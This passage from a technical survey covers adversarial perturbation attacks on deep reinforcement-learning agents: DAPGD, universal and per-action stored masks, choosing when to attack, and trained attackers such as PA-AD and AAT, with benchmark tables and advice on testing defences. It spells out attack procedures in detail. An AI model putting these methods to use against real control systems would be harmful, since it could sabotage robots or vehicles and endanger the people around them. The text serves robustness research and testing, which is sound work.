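which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as their overlap shrinks. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart, it equals $d^2/8\sigma^2$. As with the MAD attack, the gradient is zero at the original observation, so DAPGD starts by adding a little random noise and then takes 50 or 100 steps.

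Duan and colleagues tested it on agents that steer a simulated racing car, with a budget of 0.1. The three tasks are reaching a goal, driving in a circle and pressing buttons. TPGD in the table is an earlier iterative attack that also compares output distributions.

| Average return | Goal | Circle | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 26.0 | 42.1 | 9.1 |
| FGSM | 23.1 | 40.9 | 7.5 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 24.6 | 41.4 | 8.4 |
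| PGD, 100 steps | 23.0 | 40.9 | 7.0 |
| TPGD, 50 steps | 20.3 | 33.9 | 6.5 |
| DAPGD, 50 steps | 20.1 | 33.4 | 5.9 |
| DAPGD, 100 steps | 20.0 | 33.5 | 5.4 |

Fifty steps of PGD did less damage than a single FGSM step in all three tasks, and a hundred steps did about the same or slightly more. PGD draws new sample actions at every step, so its steps may partly cancel out. Changing the objective increased the damage much more than doubling the number of steps did. TPGD already achieves most of that increase, so comparing distributions seems to matter more than which distance is used.

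Duan and colleagues then trained the agents further against 50-step PGD and attacked them again. In the button task, the agent's return was now 9.0 under 100-step PGD, close to the undefended agent's score without an attack, but still only 7.5 under 50-step DAPGD. A tester who reuses the attack from training can therefore overestimate a defence, even if the attack takes many steps.

Oikarinen and colleagues found that in some games their agents scored slightly more under PGD than without an attack, because the actions the attack caused were sometimes better than the original ones. This is another sign of a weak objective, which more gradient steps would not fix.

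### Testing without a deadline

A tester can pause the simulator, so the time limit is no reason to stop after one step. A defence that holds only against FGSM may fail against an attacker with a faster computer or a better program.

Results from image classification suggest that the number of gradient steps matters in training as well as testing. Networks trained on single-step perturbations can suddenly become vulnerable to iterative attacks while still resisting FGSM, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Make Some Noise* (2022) found that even training with two-step PGD can fail this way at larger budgets. It also proposed an improved single-step method, but the robustness gap between that method and ten-step training grew with the budget.

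Iterative attacks can give false confidence too. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers with a reinforcement-learning objective. One network's accuracy under PGD was 56%, compared with 5% after ordinary training. But perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained network still made it misclassify images. The weaknesses remained, but PGD often missed them because the training had made the gradients small and erratic.

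Their networks were classifiers, so the result may not carry over to game-playing agents, but it gives testers a reason to try perturbations from a substitute agent even when they have full access to the real one. Testers can also check whether a defence that filters the image before it reaches the agent still works when the attacker accounts for the filter when computing the perturbation. In experiments by Zhang, Tan and colleagues, compression and smoothing recovered part of the lost performance, but less of it against such an attacker.

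A tester can check whether an attack works by giving it an unlimited budget, because no classifier should survive an attacker who can change every pixel completely. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that one of its classifiers still resisted 16% of such attacks with an iterative method, which shows that the attack was failing. Against an agent, an unlimited attacker can present any observation, so the return should collapse unless the agent ignores what it sees or its actions hardly affect the return.

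Random restarts are another check that takes little compute. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* ran ten-step PGD from five random starting points and kept the worst result. This lowered the agents' success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with a single start, but did not change the ranking of the defences.

Such tests take time but are usually practical. At Ali and colleagues' speed, attacking 1,250 observations with 20-step PGD takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor. A more thorough search, with 100 steps from each of five starting points, would take about 50 minutes.

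## Precomputed, reused and selectively timed perturbations

An attacker on a live system can meet the deadline by doing most of the computation before the episode starts. For example, the attacker can compute a universal perturbation, which is one fixed pattern for all observations. During the episode, the attacker only has to add this pattern to each observation.

### Building one pattern for a whole game

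Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal perturbations for image classifiers in 2017, and Tekgul and colleagues adapted the method to agents. The attacker needs the agent's weights and one recorded episode.

1. Record every observation in the episode and copy the agent's network.
2. Keep only the critical observations, where the choice of action matters most. To find them, turn each observation's Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, and keep the observation if their variance is at least the episode's average.
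3. Start with a pattern $r$ of zeros and go through the kept observations. If adding $r$ already changes the agent's action, move on.
4. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that flips the action, add it to $r$, and cut back any entry that exceeds the budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until $r$ changes the action on 95% of the kept observations, or until a maximum number of passes.

For step 4, the attacker uses an algorithm called DeepFool, which treats the network as linear near the current point. Suppose the preferred action leads an alternative by a gap $d$ in Q-value, and $w$ is the gradient of the alternative's Q-value minus the preferred action's. The shortest change that closes the gap is

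$$\Delta r = \frac{d}{\|w\|_2^2}\; w.$$

DeepFool takes this step towards the nearest alternative, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the action changes. In the earlier invented example, with a gap of 0.2 and 28,224 gradient entries of size 0.01, the step changes each input by about 0.0007. A budget of 0.01 allows many such corrections, but a later one can undo an earlier one, so the attacker may need several passes.

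Tekgul and colleagues test two versions. UAP-S has a separate pattern for each of the four stacked frames, while UAP-O adds the same pattern to all four. In many Atari programs, a frame stays in the stack for four decisions and moves back one place each time, so UAP-S would have to change the frame's pattern after the agent has stored it. An attacker who cannot rewrite the agent's memory cannot do this, but can still use UAP-O because a frame's pattern stays the same as it moves.

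In a third, simpler attack, OSFW(U), the attacker averages the gradients over the first part of the recorded episode and takes the sign of each component of the result, which amounts to FGSM on an average observation.

### Costs and returns

The table gives the computation times for attacks on the Pong DQN agent, and the returns of DQN agents in Pong and in Freeway, a road-crossing game, with a perturbation budget of 0.01.

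| Attack | Preparation (s) | Online cost (ms) | Return, Pong | Return, Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| FGSM | none | 1.3 | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| UAP-S | 36 | 0.027 | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | 138 | 0.027 | −19.8 | 4.0 |
| OSFW(U) | 5.3 | 0.027 | −21.0 | 0.5 |

Adding a stored pattern takes about one six-hundredth of the time between frames, so even very slow hardware could add it in time. Using one reduces the damage only a little, though the difference is clearer at smaller budgets. FGSM did the most damage overall, UAP-S needed a budget of 0.004 to halve the return in every game, and Tekgul and colleagues consider UAP-O effective from 0.006.

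On the simulated robots, preparing UAP-S took 9 seconds for Walker2d and 36 for Humanoid. FGSM did more damage on Humanoid, while UAP-S did more on Walker2d at budgets of 0.12 and above. These attacks needed budgets of about 0.2 to work well because they all aim to lower the agent's estimate of the situation's value, the flawed objective described earlier. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about fixed patterns in general.

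### The sequential attack and its missed deadline

OSFW(U) is an offline version of the attack by Xiao and colleagues. The attacker builds the pattern from the first $k$ frames of the episode under attack. In tests with estimated gradients, 10 frames were enough in Pong, and 60 worked reasonably well in the driving simulator TORCS. In the racing game Enduro, 160 worked better than 10 or 60.

The original attack took 5 to 7 seconds to prepare in Pong, far too long for a live game, but the delay probably comes from the implementation rather than the method. A preparation time of 5.3 seconds is about 4,000 times as long as one FGSM step against the same agent. At the speed of that step, computing 160 gradients would take 0.2 seconds. An attacker could also compute each gradient as its frame arrives and keep a running sum, so that the pattern is ready almost immediately after the last frame.

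The black-box version is harder to speed up. Xiao and colleagues save queries by using only the 20% of frames with the largest variance in Q-values. With 60 frames, that leaves 12, and at about 1,200 queries per frame and 0.4 ms per query, the attacker would still need about 6 seconds.

Building the pattern online also forces the attacker to start again in every episode and makes the pattern depend on what happens in the opening frames. Tekgul and colleagues saw the attack's effect fluctuate heavily against one Breakout agent for this reason.

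Averaging gradients also seems to rely on frames that look alike. When Tekgul and colleagues tried OSFW(U) on a classifier of varied photographs, it changed at most 30% of the labels. They compare this with the 78% reported in the paper that introduced the original universal perturbation method.

### One stored pattern for each action

A universal perturbation makes the agent act wrongly but doesn't let the attacker choose what it does instead. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020), in *CopyCAT*, get this control by storing one pattern, or mask, for each action. The attacker collects a set $D$ of observations and finds the mask that makes action $a$ as likely as possible on average:

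$$\delta_a = \arg\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \pi(a \mid x + \delta),$$

while keeping the mask small. During the game, the attacker decides which action the agent should take next and adds the mask for that action. In Pong this requires six masks, or three if the attacker ignores actions that have the same effect.

Schott and colleagues estimate that preparing the attack takes tens to thousands of forward and backward passes, and that applying it takes none. That is right for adding a mask, but an attacker who uses a second network to choose the actions also has to run that network, which takes less than half a millisecond for a network like the Pong DQN agent's. The attacker alters observations only as they arrive and does not change the agent's memory.

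An attacker can use this kind of control for any purpose. In a Space Invaders experiment by Hussenot and colleagues, described by Wu and colleagues, targeted perturbations raised a DQN agent's score to nearly the average of Rainbow, a stronger algorithm. The result shows how completely an attacker can control an agent, but it doesn't show that stored masks work equally well, because these perturbations targeted individual frames.

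### Why one pattern works on many observations

A simple linear model suggests an explanation. Suppose an agent scores each action $a$ as $w_a \cdot s$, a weighted sum of the observation, and takes the action with the highest score. If the attacker adds $\epsilon\, w_b$ to the observation, action $b$ gains on action $a$ by

$$\epsilon\,\big(\|w_b\|^2 - w_a \cdot w_b\big).$$

This expression doesn't depend on the observation $s$, so the same pattern pushes the agent towards $b$ in every situation. Korkmaz uses a model like this to argue that such directions arise naturally, and tests whether real agents have them.

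The tests used agents trained with a variant of DQN on six Atari games. Korkmaz computed a perturbation from one randomly chosen observation and added it to every observation in another episode, of the same game or a different one. Random noise of the same size did little harm. The table gives the loss of return on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the loss from always choosing the worst action). C&W is the Carlini–Wagner attack, and ENR is a variant that concentrates the change on fewer pixels.

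| Source of the perturbation | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENR, recomputed every time | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| ENR, one observation, same game | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| ENR, one observation, other game | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C&W, recomputed every time | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
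| C&W, one observation, same game | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| C&W, one observation, other game | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Random noise | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

With ENR, reusing one perturbation often did more damage than computing a new one for every observation. In JamesBond, the recomputed perturbations pushed the agent towards different actions, while the fixed one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions were switched to the same one, and the agent got stuck. This repeated push towards one action fits the linear model.

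A pattern's effect depends on how the attacker finds it. A pattern computed with C&W from a single observation had almost no effect in JamesBond and little in BankHeist. An attacker who fits the pattern to a whole episode, as in UAP-S, relies less on luck.

Korkmaz concludes that agents learn the same fragile features in different games. Patterns from ordinary agents also harmed robustly trained agents. Korkmaz's conclusion is plausible, but random noise is a weak comparison. Tekgul and colleagues cite work in which simple procedural noise patterns, made without any knowledge of the network, fooled image classifiers. Some structured patterns may therefore disturb almost any network of this type, whatever game it has learned.

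### Preparing offline and finishing online

An iterative attack can also start from a stored pattern. In *ROOM*, Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022) test this on image classifiers. For each pair of original and target class, they compute perturbations for a set of images and store the one that correlates most strongly with the rest. When a new image arrives, PGD starts from the stored perturbation and runs until time is up.

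The table gives the classifier's accuracy after a few steps of PGD from three starting points. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Images | Steps | From zero | From random noise | From the stored pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 76.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 84.9% | 47.0% | 13.7% |
| Small photographs | 1 | 71.7% | 62.1% | 48.8% |
| Small photographs | 4 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
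| Large photographs | 1 | 75.0% | 71.9% | 55.6% |
| Large photographs | 5 | 15.6% | 12.5% | 8.4% |

The stored pattern helps most when there is time for only a few steps, but the comparison exaggerates its advantage. On the digits, each step was about 0.03 and the budget was 0.3, so two steps from zero could use only a fifth of the budget, while the stored pattern could use much more of it from the start. For one or two steps, a fairer comparison would be with FGSM, which uses the whole budget in a single step.

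In an attack on an agent, CopyCAT's masks could serve as the stored patterns. The attacker would add the mask for the desired action and spend the remaining time adjusting it to the current frame. Guesmi and colleagues did not test agents, so how much an attack on an agent would gain is unknown.

### Spreading the steps over several frames

Successive frames look alike, so the perturbation for the previous frame is another good starting point. Kos and Song reused a perturbation for nine more frames without weakening the attack, so an attacker could keep applying an old perturbation while computing the next. If the attacker spends five frames, or 83 ms, computing each perturbation and then uses it for five frames, it is never more than nine frames old. At 1.3 ms per step, 83 ms is enough for about 60 steps of PGD. But Kos and Song's reused perturbations, tested in Pong, came from a single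 step, and a perturbation that PGD has fitted closely to one frame may become less effective sooner.

An attacker can also take one step per frame and carry the result forward:

$$\eta_t = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\eta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s_t + \eta_{t-1})\big)\Big).$$

This is PGD with a new frame at every step, so each frame takes only one gradient. If the frame never changed, it would be ordinary PGD.

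Attacks usually discard this information. *CIVA* (2026), which studies agents that learn an internal model of their environment, describes a version of the MAD attack that runs several PGD steps on every frame, starting each frame from a zero perturbation. As noted earlier, the MAD attack's gradient is zero at that point, so only rounding errors can get it started. Starting from the previous frame's perturbation would avoid this.

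Momentum is a related idea. The attacker keeps a running total of past gradients and uses its signs:

$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1}, \qquad \eta_t = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(m_t).$$

With $\mu = 0.9$, a gradient from ten decisions ago has 35% of the weight of the newest one. If the attacker measures each gradient on the unaltered frame, the method is a moving version of the sequential attack and smooths out erratic gradients. To get the benefit of iteration as well, the attacker must measure the gradient on the frame with the previous perturbation added. Ali and colleagues used momentum between steps on a single observation, not from one observation to the next.

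Momentum can work against the attacker when the agent's preferred action changes. Suppose an agent with two actions has preferred "up" for so long that, with $\mu = 0.9$, the running total has settled at ten times the size of one normalised gradient. The ball then bounces and the agent prefers "down". The gradient of the loss reverses, but the old total outweighs the new gradients for six decisions, or 0.4 seconds in Pong, and during that time the attack pushes the agent towards "down", the action it already prefers. The attacker can avoid this by resetting the total whenever the preferred action changes, or by pushing towards one chosen action throughout.

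### Choosing when to attack

Attackers can also perturb fewer observations. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) describes the general form of such an attack, in which a rule returns true or false for each observation and the attacker perturbs only the observations for which it returns true.

An episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible choices of when to attack, so Lin and colleagues use a shortcut. They attack when the agent strongly prefers its best action to its worst:

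$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s) \ \ge\ \beta.$$

For DQN, they first apply a softmax to the Q-values. The threshold $\beta$ controls how often they attack. When the rule is satisfied, they use a Carlini–Wagner perturbation to make the agent take its least preferred action. On average over five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking every step.

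Kos and Song instead attack when the agent's value function is above a threshold, to disrupt the agent when it is close to a reward. In Pong, this did much more damage than attacking every tenth frame, although both methods used about 120 perturbations per game. A high value only roughly indicates when to attack, though. In the earlier Seaquest example, the value estimate peaked just before the torpedo hit, when the agent's next action probably no longer mattered.

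Xiao and colleagues offer a proof that attacks lower the return more when they target states where the Q-values vary more. But they assume that the attacked action loses more in such states, which is most of what they set out to prove.

All these rules use the agent's own outputs to decide when to attack. The critical point attack in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses predictions of future states instead. The attacker trains a model to predict the next state, tries out every short sequence of wrong actions in the model, and compares each outcome with what would happen without an attack. The attacker needs a measure of danger for each task, such as the car's distance from the centre of the road in TORCS. If some sequence raises the danger by more than a threshold, the attacker forces the agent to carry it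 out.

In their antagonist attack, the attacker trains a second network, with the agent's reward reversed, to decide when to attack and which action to force. This attack doesn't use the measure of danger. The table gives the number of attacked steps each method needed for a similar effect in their tests.

| Rule | Pong | Breakout | TORCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference gap (Lin and colleagues) | 6 | 5 | about 80 |
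| Antagonist | 3 | 3 | – |
| Critical point | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The antagonist also needed only one to five steps on four simulated control tasks, where the preference rule doesn't apply because the actions are continuous.

The step counts for the Atari games seem to cover a single point or life, not a whole game, because the six steps in Pong were 9% of the total, which implies a stretch of about 67 steps. If so, the attacker would have to attack about 42 steps to make the agent lose 21 points in a row. Sun and colleagues also contrast their two steps with the 25% of steps that Lin and colleagues reported, but in their own tests the preference rule needed only 9% in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout.

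The difference is much larger in TORCS. The preference rule tends to attack on straight stretches, where the agent can earn the most reward and so strongly prefers one action, but a wrong move there is easy to correct. The critical point attack targets corners, where the car is unstable and one steering mistake usually causes a crash or loss of control.

This approach requires a lot of preparation and knowledge. Sun and colleagues trained their prediction models on about 20 million frames. For the Atari games, the models predict the contents of the console's memory rather than the picture, so the attacker needs access to that memory as well as to the agent's observations.

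### Whether attacking rarely relaxes the time limit

Selective timing lowers an attack's average computation time per decision but doesn't make each perturbation faster to compute. Against the Pong DQN agent, 100 steps of PGD take about 130 ms, and the attacker has about 66 ms per decision. Perturbing only a quarter of the observations lowers the average to 33 ms, which is within that limit, but each perturbation still takes 130 ms and arrives about 64 ms late.

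The attacker must also choose when to attack before the deadline. The preference and value rules need one forward pass through the network. The critical point attack on TORCS tries 200 steering angles and predicts three steps ahead for each. Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack, which steers the agent to a chosen state, is far slower. It tests 2,000 action sequences per round, apparently for five rounds, so a target 40 steps away requires 400,000 predicted frames for every action. Even at 0.01 milliseconds per frame, that would take 4 seconds.

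Lin and colleagues use the slow Carlini–Wagner attack, as do Sun and colleagues, and neither group reports how long its perturbations take to compute. Sun and colleagues write that the antagonist can defeat a simulated robot within 20 ms, but that figure is five attacked steps of 4 ms each in simulated time, not computation time.

An attacker gains time only by predicting the critical observation before it arrives. In Pong, predicting it one decision earlier adds 67 ms. A 100-step PGD attack needs one extra decision of warning, and a 1,000-step Carlini–Wagner attack, which took 716 ms on Ali and colleagues' processor, needs about ten. The predicted observation has to be close to the real one, though the results on reused perturbations suggest that small errors matter little. The existing critical point attack doesn't provide this warning, because the attacker looks ahead from the current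 step and then attacks that same step. But in TORCS its model predicts the agent's future sensor readings, so an attacker could search for future critical moments and prepare for them. The model identified critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

Stored masks meet the deadline without any prediction. In Pong, the attacker can run the agent's network once, find that the moment is critical, and add the mask for the least preferred action, all in about half a millisecond. However, masks sometimes fail, and an attack that relies on two steps needs both to succeed, whereas one that perturbs every frame can tolerate some failures. If a mask forces its action on 80% of observations and the failures are independent, a two-step attack works 64% of the time.

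## Attackers that are themselves trained by reinforcement learning

A stored pattern is quick to add, but it stays the same whatever the agent observes. An attacker can instead train a neural network that takes each observation as input and outputs a perturbation for it. Most of the computation then happens before the attack, and each perturbation requires one forward pass and no gradient computation.

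### Turning the agent into part of the environment

Perturbing a fixed agent is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, with the agent as part of the environment. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2021 attack made simulated robots walk backwards, train the attacker as follows.

1. The attacker's network reads the true observation $s$ and proposes a change $\Delta$.
2. The attacker cuts the change back to the budget.
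3. The agent sees $s + \Delta$ and acts on it.
4. The environment returns a reward $r$ and a new observation $s'$, and the attacker records $(s, \Delta, -r, s')$.
5. After each batch of records, PPO adjusts the attacker's network so that the agent earns less.

The attacker only needs to be able to run the agent and see its rewards, and doesn't need the agent's weights. It can also replace $-r$ with a different reward, such as one for making a machine oscillate or waste energy.

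Because training counts rewards over the whole episode, the attacker can learn to plan. Suppose the attacker in the earlier delivery example starts by forcing actions at random. It sends the robot onto the bridge in a third of episodes and makes it fall in half of those. One episode in six therefore ends with a return of 0, and training reinforces the choices that led to that result.

For the simulated robots, the attacker's network has two hidden layers of 64 units, like the agent's own, so it computes a perturbation in about the time the agent takes to make a decision. It should therefore be faster than FGSM, which needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass.

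### Russo and Proutiere's attack

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already trained attackers this way. DQN needs a separate output for every possible perturbation, so they could not use it on full observations. They instead used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), whose network outputs a single continuous action, and added a final layer that shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the budget.

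They also simplified what the attacker has to learn. If two altered observations make the agent take the same action, they have the same consequences. For an agent that doesn't randomise, the attacker's Q-value is therefore

$$Q_{\text{attacker}}(s,\hat s) = -\,Q_{\text{agent under attack}}\big(s,\ \pi(\hat s)\big).$$

The attacker can learn a value for each of the agent's actions instead of one for each possible image. But to train its own network with these values, it has to backpropagate through $\pi$, which requires the agent's weights.

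An agent driving an underpowered car up a hill had an average return of −103 without an attack and −135 under a gradient attack with an L2 budget of 0.05. A trained attacker with the same budget lowered the average to −163, or to −174 when gradients guided part of its exploration. Returns varied by about 30 between episodes, so the benefit of guided exploration is uncertain.

For Pong, Russo and Proutiere wrote a program that finds the ball and the two paddles in the image and reduces the image to four numbers, two for the ball's position and one for each paddle's. At each step, the attacker may shift one of these numbers by one pixel. The attacker has so few options that DQN can train it, and after 500 training episodes the agent's score was close to the lowest possible.

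This attack changes a few pixels in a single frame by whole grey levels, so the changes can be stored in an 8-bit image. But the attacker needs a similar program for every new task, and a camera image of a street is much harder to reduce to a few numbers than a Pong screen.

### PA-AD: a trained director and a gradient-based actor

In Pong, an attacker that outputs the perturbation directly has to choose 28,224 numbers at every step. At the start of training, these numbers are close to random noise, which hardly affects an Atari agent. Nearly all the attacker's attempts therefore earn the same reward, which probably leaves the training algorithm with little to learn from.

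In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun and colleagues introduce PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), an attack with two parts. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, decides how the agent's behaviour should change. The actor, which needs no training, uses the gradient of the agent's network to find a perturbation that produces this change.

Against a DQN agent, the director picks the action that the agent should take next, so in Pong it has six options. The actor then runs a targeted attack, looking for the perturbation $\eta$ that maximises

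$$\pi(\hat a \mid s+\eta) - \max_{a \ne \hat a} \pi(a \mid s+\eta),$$

where $\hat a$ is the director's choice and $\pi$ is the softmax of the Q-values.

An agent that picks actions at random from a distribution gives the attacker finer control. The director outputs a direction $d$, with one number per action and a sum of zero, to indicate which probabilities should rise and which should fall. If $\Delta\pi = \pi(\cdot \mid s+\eta) - \pi(\cdot \mid s)$ is the resulting change in the probabilities, the actor maximises

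$$\|\Delta\pi\| + \lambda \cos(\Delta\pi, d).$$

The first term favours a large change, and the second favours a change in the right direction. Varying the weight $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 5 made little difference. As with the MAD attack, the gradient is not useful at $\eta = 0$, so the actor has to start from a slightly altered observation. For continuous actions, the director chooses a target action and the actor brings the agent's action as close to it as possible.

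Sun and colleagues prove that dividing the work this way doesn't weaken the best possible attack. At least one optimal attack always pushes the action probabilities as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the director only has to find that direction. The proof assumes that the actor reaches the furthest point and that training finds the best director. In practice, the actor takes only one FGSM step, so it may fall short of that point, and training may not find the best director.

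Each perturbation therefore takes one forward pass through the director, plus one forward and one backward pass through the agent. Against the Pong DQN agent timed earlier, this should take less than 2 ms if the director is no larger than the agent. PA-AD is still a single-step attack, but training gives the step a better target. The attack also needs the agent's weights, or a substitute agent.

### Returns on simulated robots

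The table gives average returns for the same four PPO agents, with per-input budgets of 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Critic gradient (Pattanaik and colleagues) | 1,464 | 3,424 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| Change the action most (MAD) | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
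| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| Trained, direct (Zhang and colleagues) | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Trained, PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

The two trained attackers did the most damage on every robot. PA-AD's advantage over the direct attacker was largest on Ant, which observes 111 numbers, while the others observe 11 to 17. The direct attacker did better on HalfCheetah, but the difference was no larger than the variation between episodes.

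The comparison makes the trained attackers look stronger than they typically are, because their figures are the best of many attempts. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each agent and reported the agent's lowest return. The PA-AD result is the best of 50 and the Robust Sarsa result the best of 30.

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can fail under most settings. Sun and colleagues tried 216 settings on Walker2d. The direct attacker brought the agent's return below 2,000 with only one of them, and with most the return stayed between 4,000 and 4,500, close to normal. PA-AD brought it below 2,000 with about a fifth of the settings. Training one attacker and seeing no damage is therefore weak evidence that the agent is robust.

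A trained attacker may fall short of the strongest possible attack, even when it is the best of many attempts. Zhang and colleagues attacked 28 agents, including many trained to resist attacks, and Robust Sarsa did more damage than the trained attacker on five of them. An optimal attacker would have done at least as much damage as Robust Sarsa on every agent.

### Returns on Atari games

The next table shows how DQN agents performed under attack in tests by Sun and colleagues. The ten-step attack with momentum has the same aim as FGSM and is the closest to PGD in this comparison. Both RL attackers were trained for 5 million frames.

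| Game | Budget | No attack | FGSM | Momentum, 10 steps | MAD, 10 steps | Trained, direct | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
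| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 775 | 869 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 26 | 130 | 202 | 0 |

PA-AD takes a single gradient step toward an action that a trained director chooses. This did more damage than taking ten gradient steps away from the agent's preferred action, although the difference was negligible in Seaquest and within normal variation against an A2C agent in Pong. The direct attacker did about as little damage as random noise, which fits the explanation that it had too many numbers to choose and too little feedback.

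All these budgets are too small for an 8-bit image to carry. The one for Pong is a twentieth of a grey level.

Against defended agents, Sun and colleagues replaced the actor's single step with 30 steps of PGD and gave every other attack 30 steps too. In RoadRunner, the RADIAL agent normally scored about 39,100. It still scored 38,214 under PA-AD with a budget of 1/255, which it was trained for. With a budget of 3/255, PGD away from the agent's preferred action reduced its score to 9,808, and PA-AD reduced it to 1,366. Thirty steps would fit between two Pong decisions, but not within one frame.

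### AAT: conditioning on earlier perturbations

All these networks compute a perturbation from the current observation alone. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AAT, an attacker that also uses recent history. AAT is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It reads recent observations, actions and its own earlier perturbations in windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps, and outputs the next perturbation.

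AAT learns from recordings instead of by trial and error. For white-box attacks, He and colleagues recorded 40,000 episodes in which other methods attacked the agent. A fifth came from FGSM, a fifth from random noise and the rest from three attacks that choose their moments. From these recordings, AAT learns how much more harm each perturbation did than was usual in that situation. This difference, the advantage $A$, can be badly overestimated for unfamiliar situations, so AAT uses

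$$\tilde A = \frac{A}{1+\lambda|A|},$$

which always stays between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$. During an attack, a second network predicts the highest advantage available, and the transformer produces a perturbation to match it.

AAT can thus combine the most effective moments of mediocre attacks, but only if its recordings contain such moments. When the recordings came only from random attacks, a DQN agent in Seaquest still scored 2,326 points, compared with its usual 2,385.

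The table gives returns for DQN agents. In the black-box tests, the attackers prepared their perturbations on a substitute agent. The last column gives white-box results for an agent trained on attacks.

| Attack | Breakout, white-box | Breakout, black-box | Pong, white-box | Pong, black-box | Pong, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 356 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 17.9 |
| FGSM | 34 | 118 | −20.3 | 18.4 | 16.1 |
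| PA-AD | 46 | 98 | −21.0 | −10.3 | −4.7 |
| AAT | 7 | 28 | −21.0 | −18.3 | −10.2 |

AAT's budget limits the perturbation's L2 length to 1.5, which is about 0.009 per pixel if spread evenly over a stack of four frames with pixel values from 0 to 1. With full access to an undefended Pong agent, FGSM did as well as the trained attackers. FGSM had almost no effect on the defended agent, or when it computed perturbations on a substitute model instead of the agent's own network. AAT still made the agent lose most points in both cases.

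AAT's lead over PA-AD is less certain. In these tests PA-AD did less damage than FGSM in Breakout, but Sun and colleagues found the reverse with an A2C agent, whose return was 86 under FGSM and 44 under PA-AD. Different settings may explain this. There is also less black-box evidence than there appears to be. In Qbert, every black-box average is identical to the white-box one, as are most averages in Seaquest and Space Invaders. This is probably a copying error, which leaves three games with usable black-box results.

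It is also unclear how much the memory contributes. In the state-adversarial model described earlier, at least one optimal attack depends only on the current state, so an attacker with memory can't do better. Memory could still make a good attack easier to learn. He et al. found that three windows worked better than one. That result is consistent with memory helping learning, but it doesn't show how AAT would perform without memory.

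AAT took 1.6 ms per perturbation in Pong, compared with 5.3 ms for "FGSM", but He and colleagues describe that FGSM as taking several gradient steps. The true single-step attack timed earlier took 1.3 ms on an older graphics card, so AAT is probably no faster than a single step.

### Practice time and access to the agent

Sun and colleagues trained each attacker for 2 million steps on the smaller robots, which took 1.4 to 1.9 hours in simulation. A physical robot that acts every 8 ms would need about four and a half hours of continuous operation for the same number of steps. Training 100 attackers to find a good one would take more than 18 days, and the robot's owner would see it fall over repeatedly. Someone mounting a realistic attack therefore needs a simulator and a copy of the agent, or a close substitute.

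The substitute does not have to match the victim exactly. Russo and Proutiere trained each attacker against one agent and tested it on three that had learned the same task, and saw no real difference in the damage. AAT's black-box results in Pong and Breakout also support this. But these victims had not learned to resist the attacker. If the owner retrains the agent on the attacker's perturbations, the attacker may have to train again. The best-documented contest of this kind is in the board game Go, where the attacker doesn't alter the agent's observations.

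### Attacking through an opponent's behaviour

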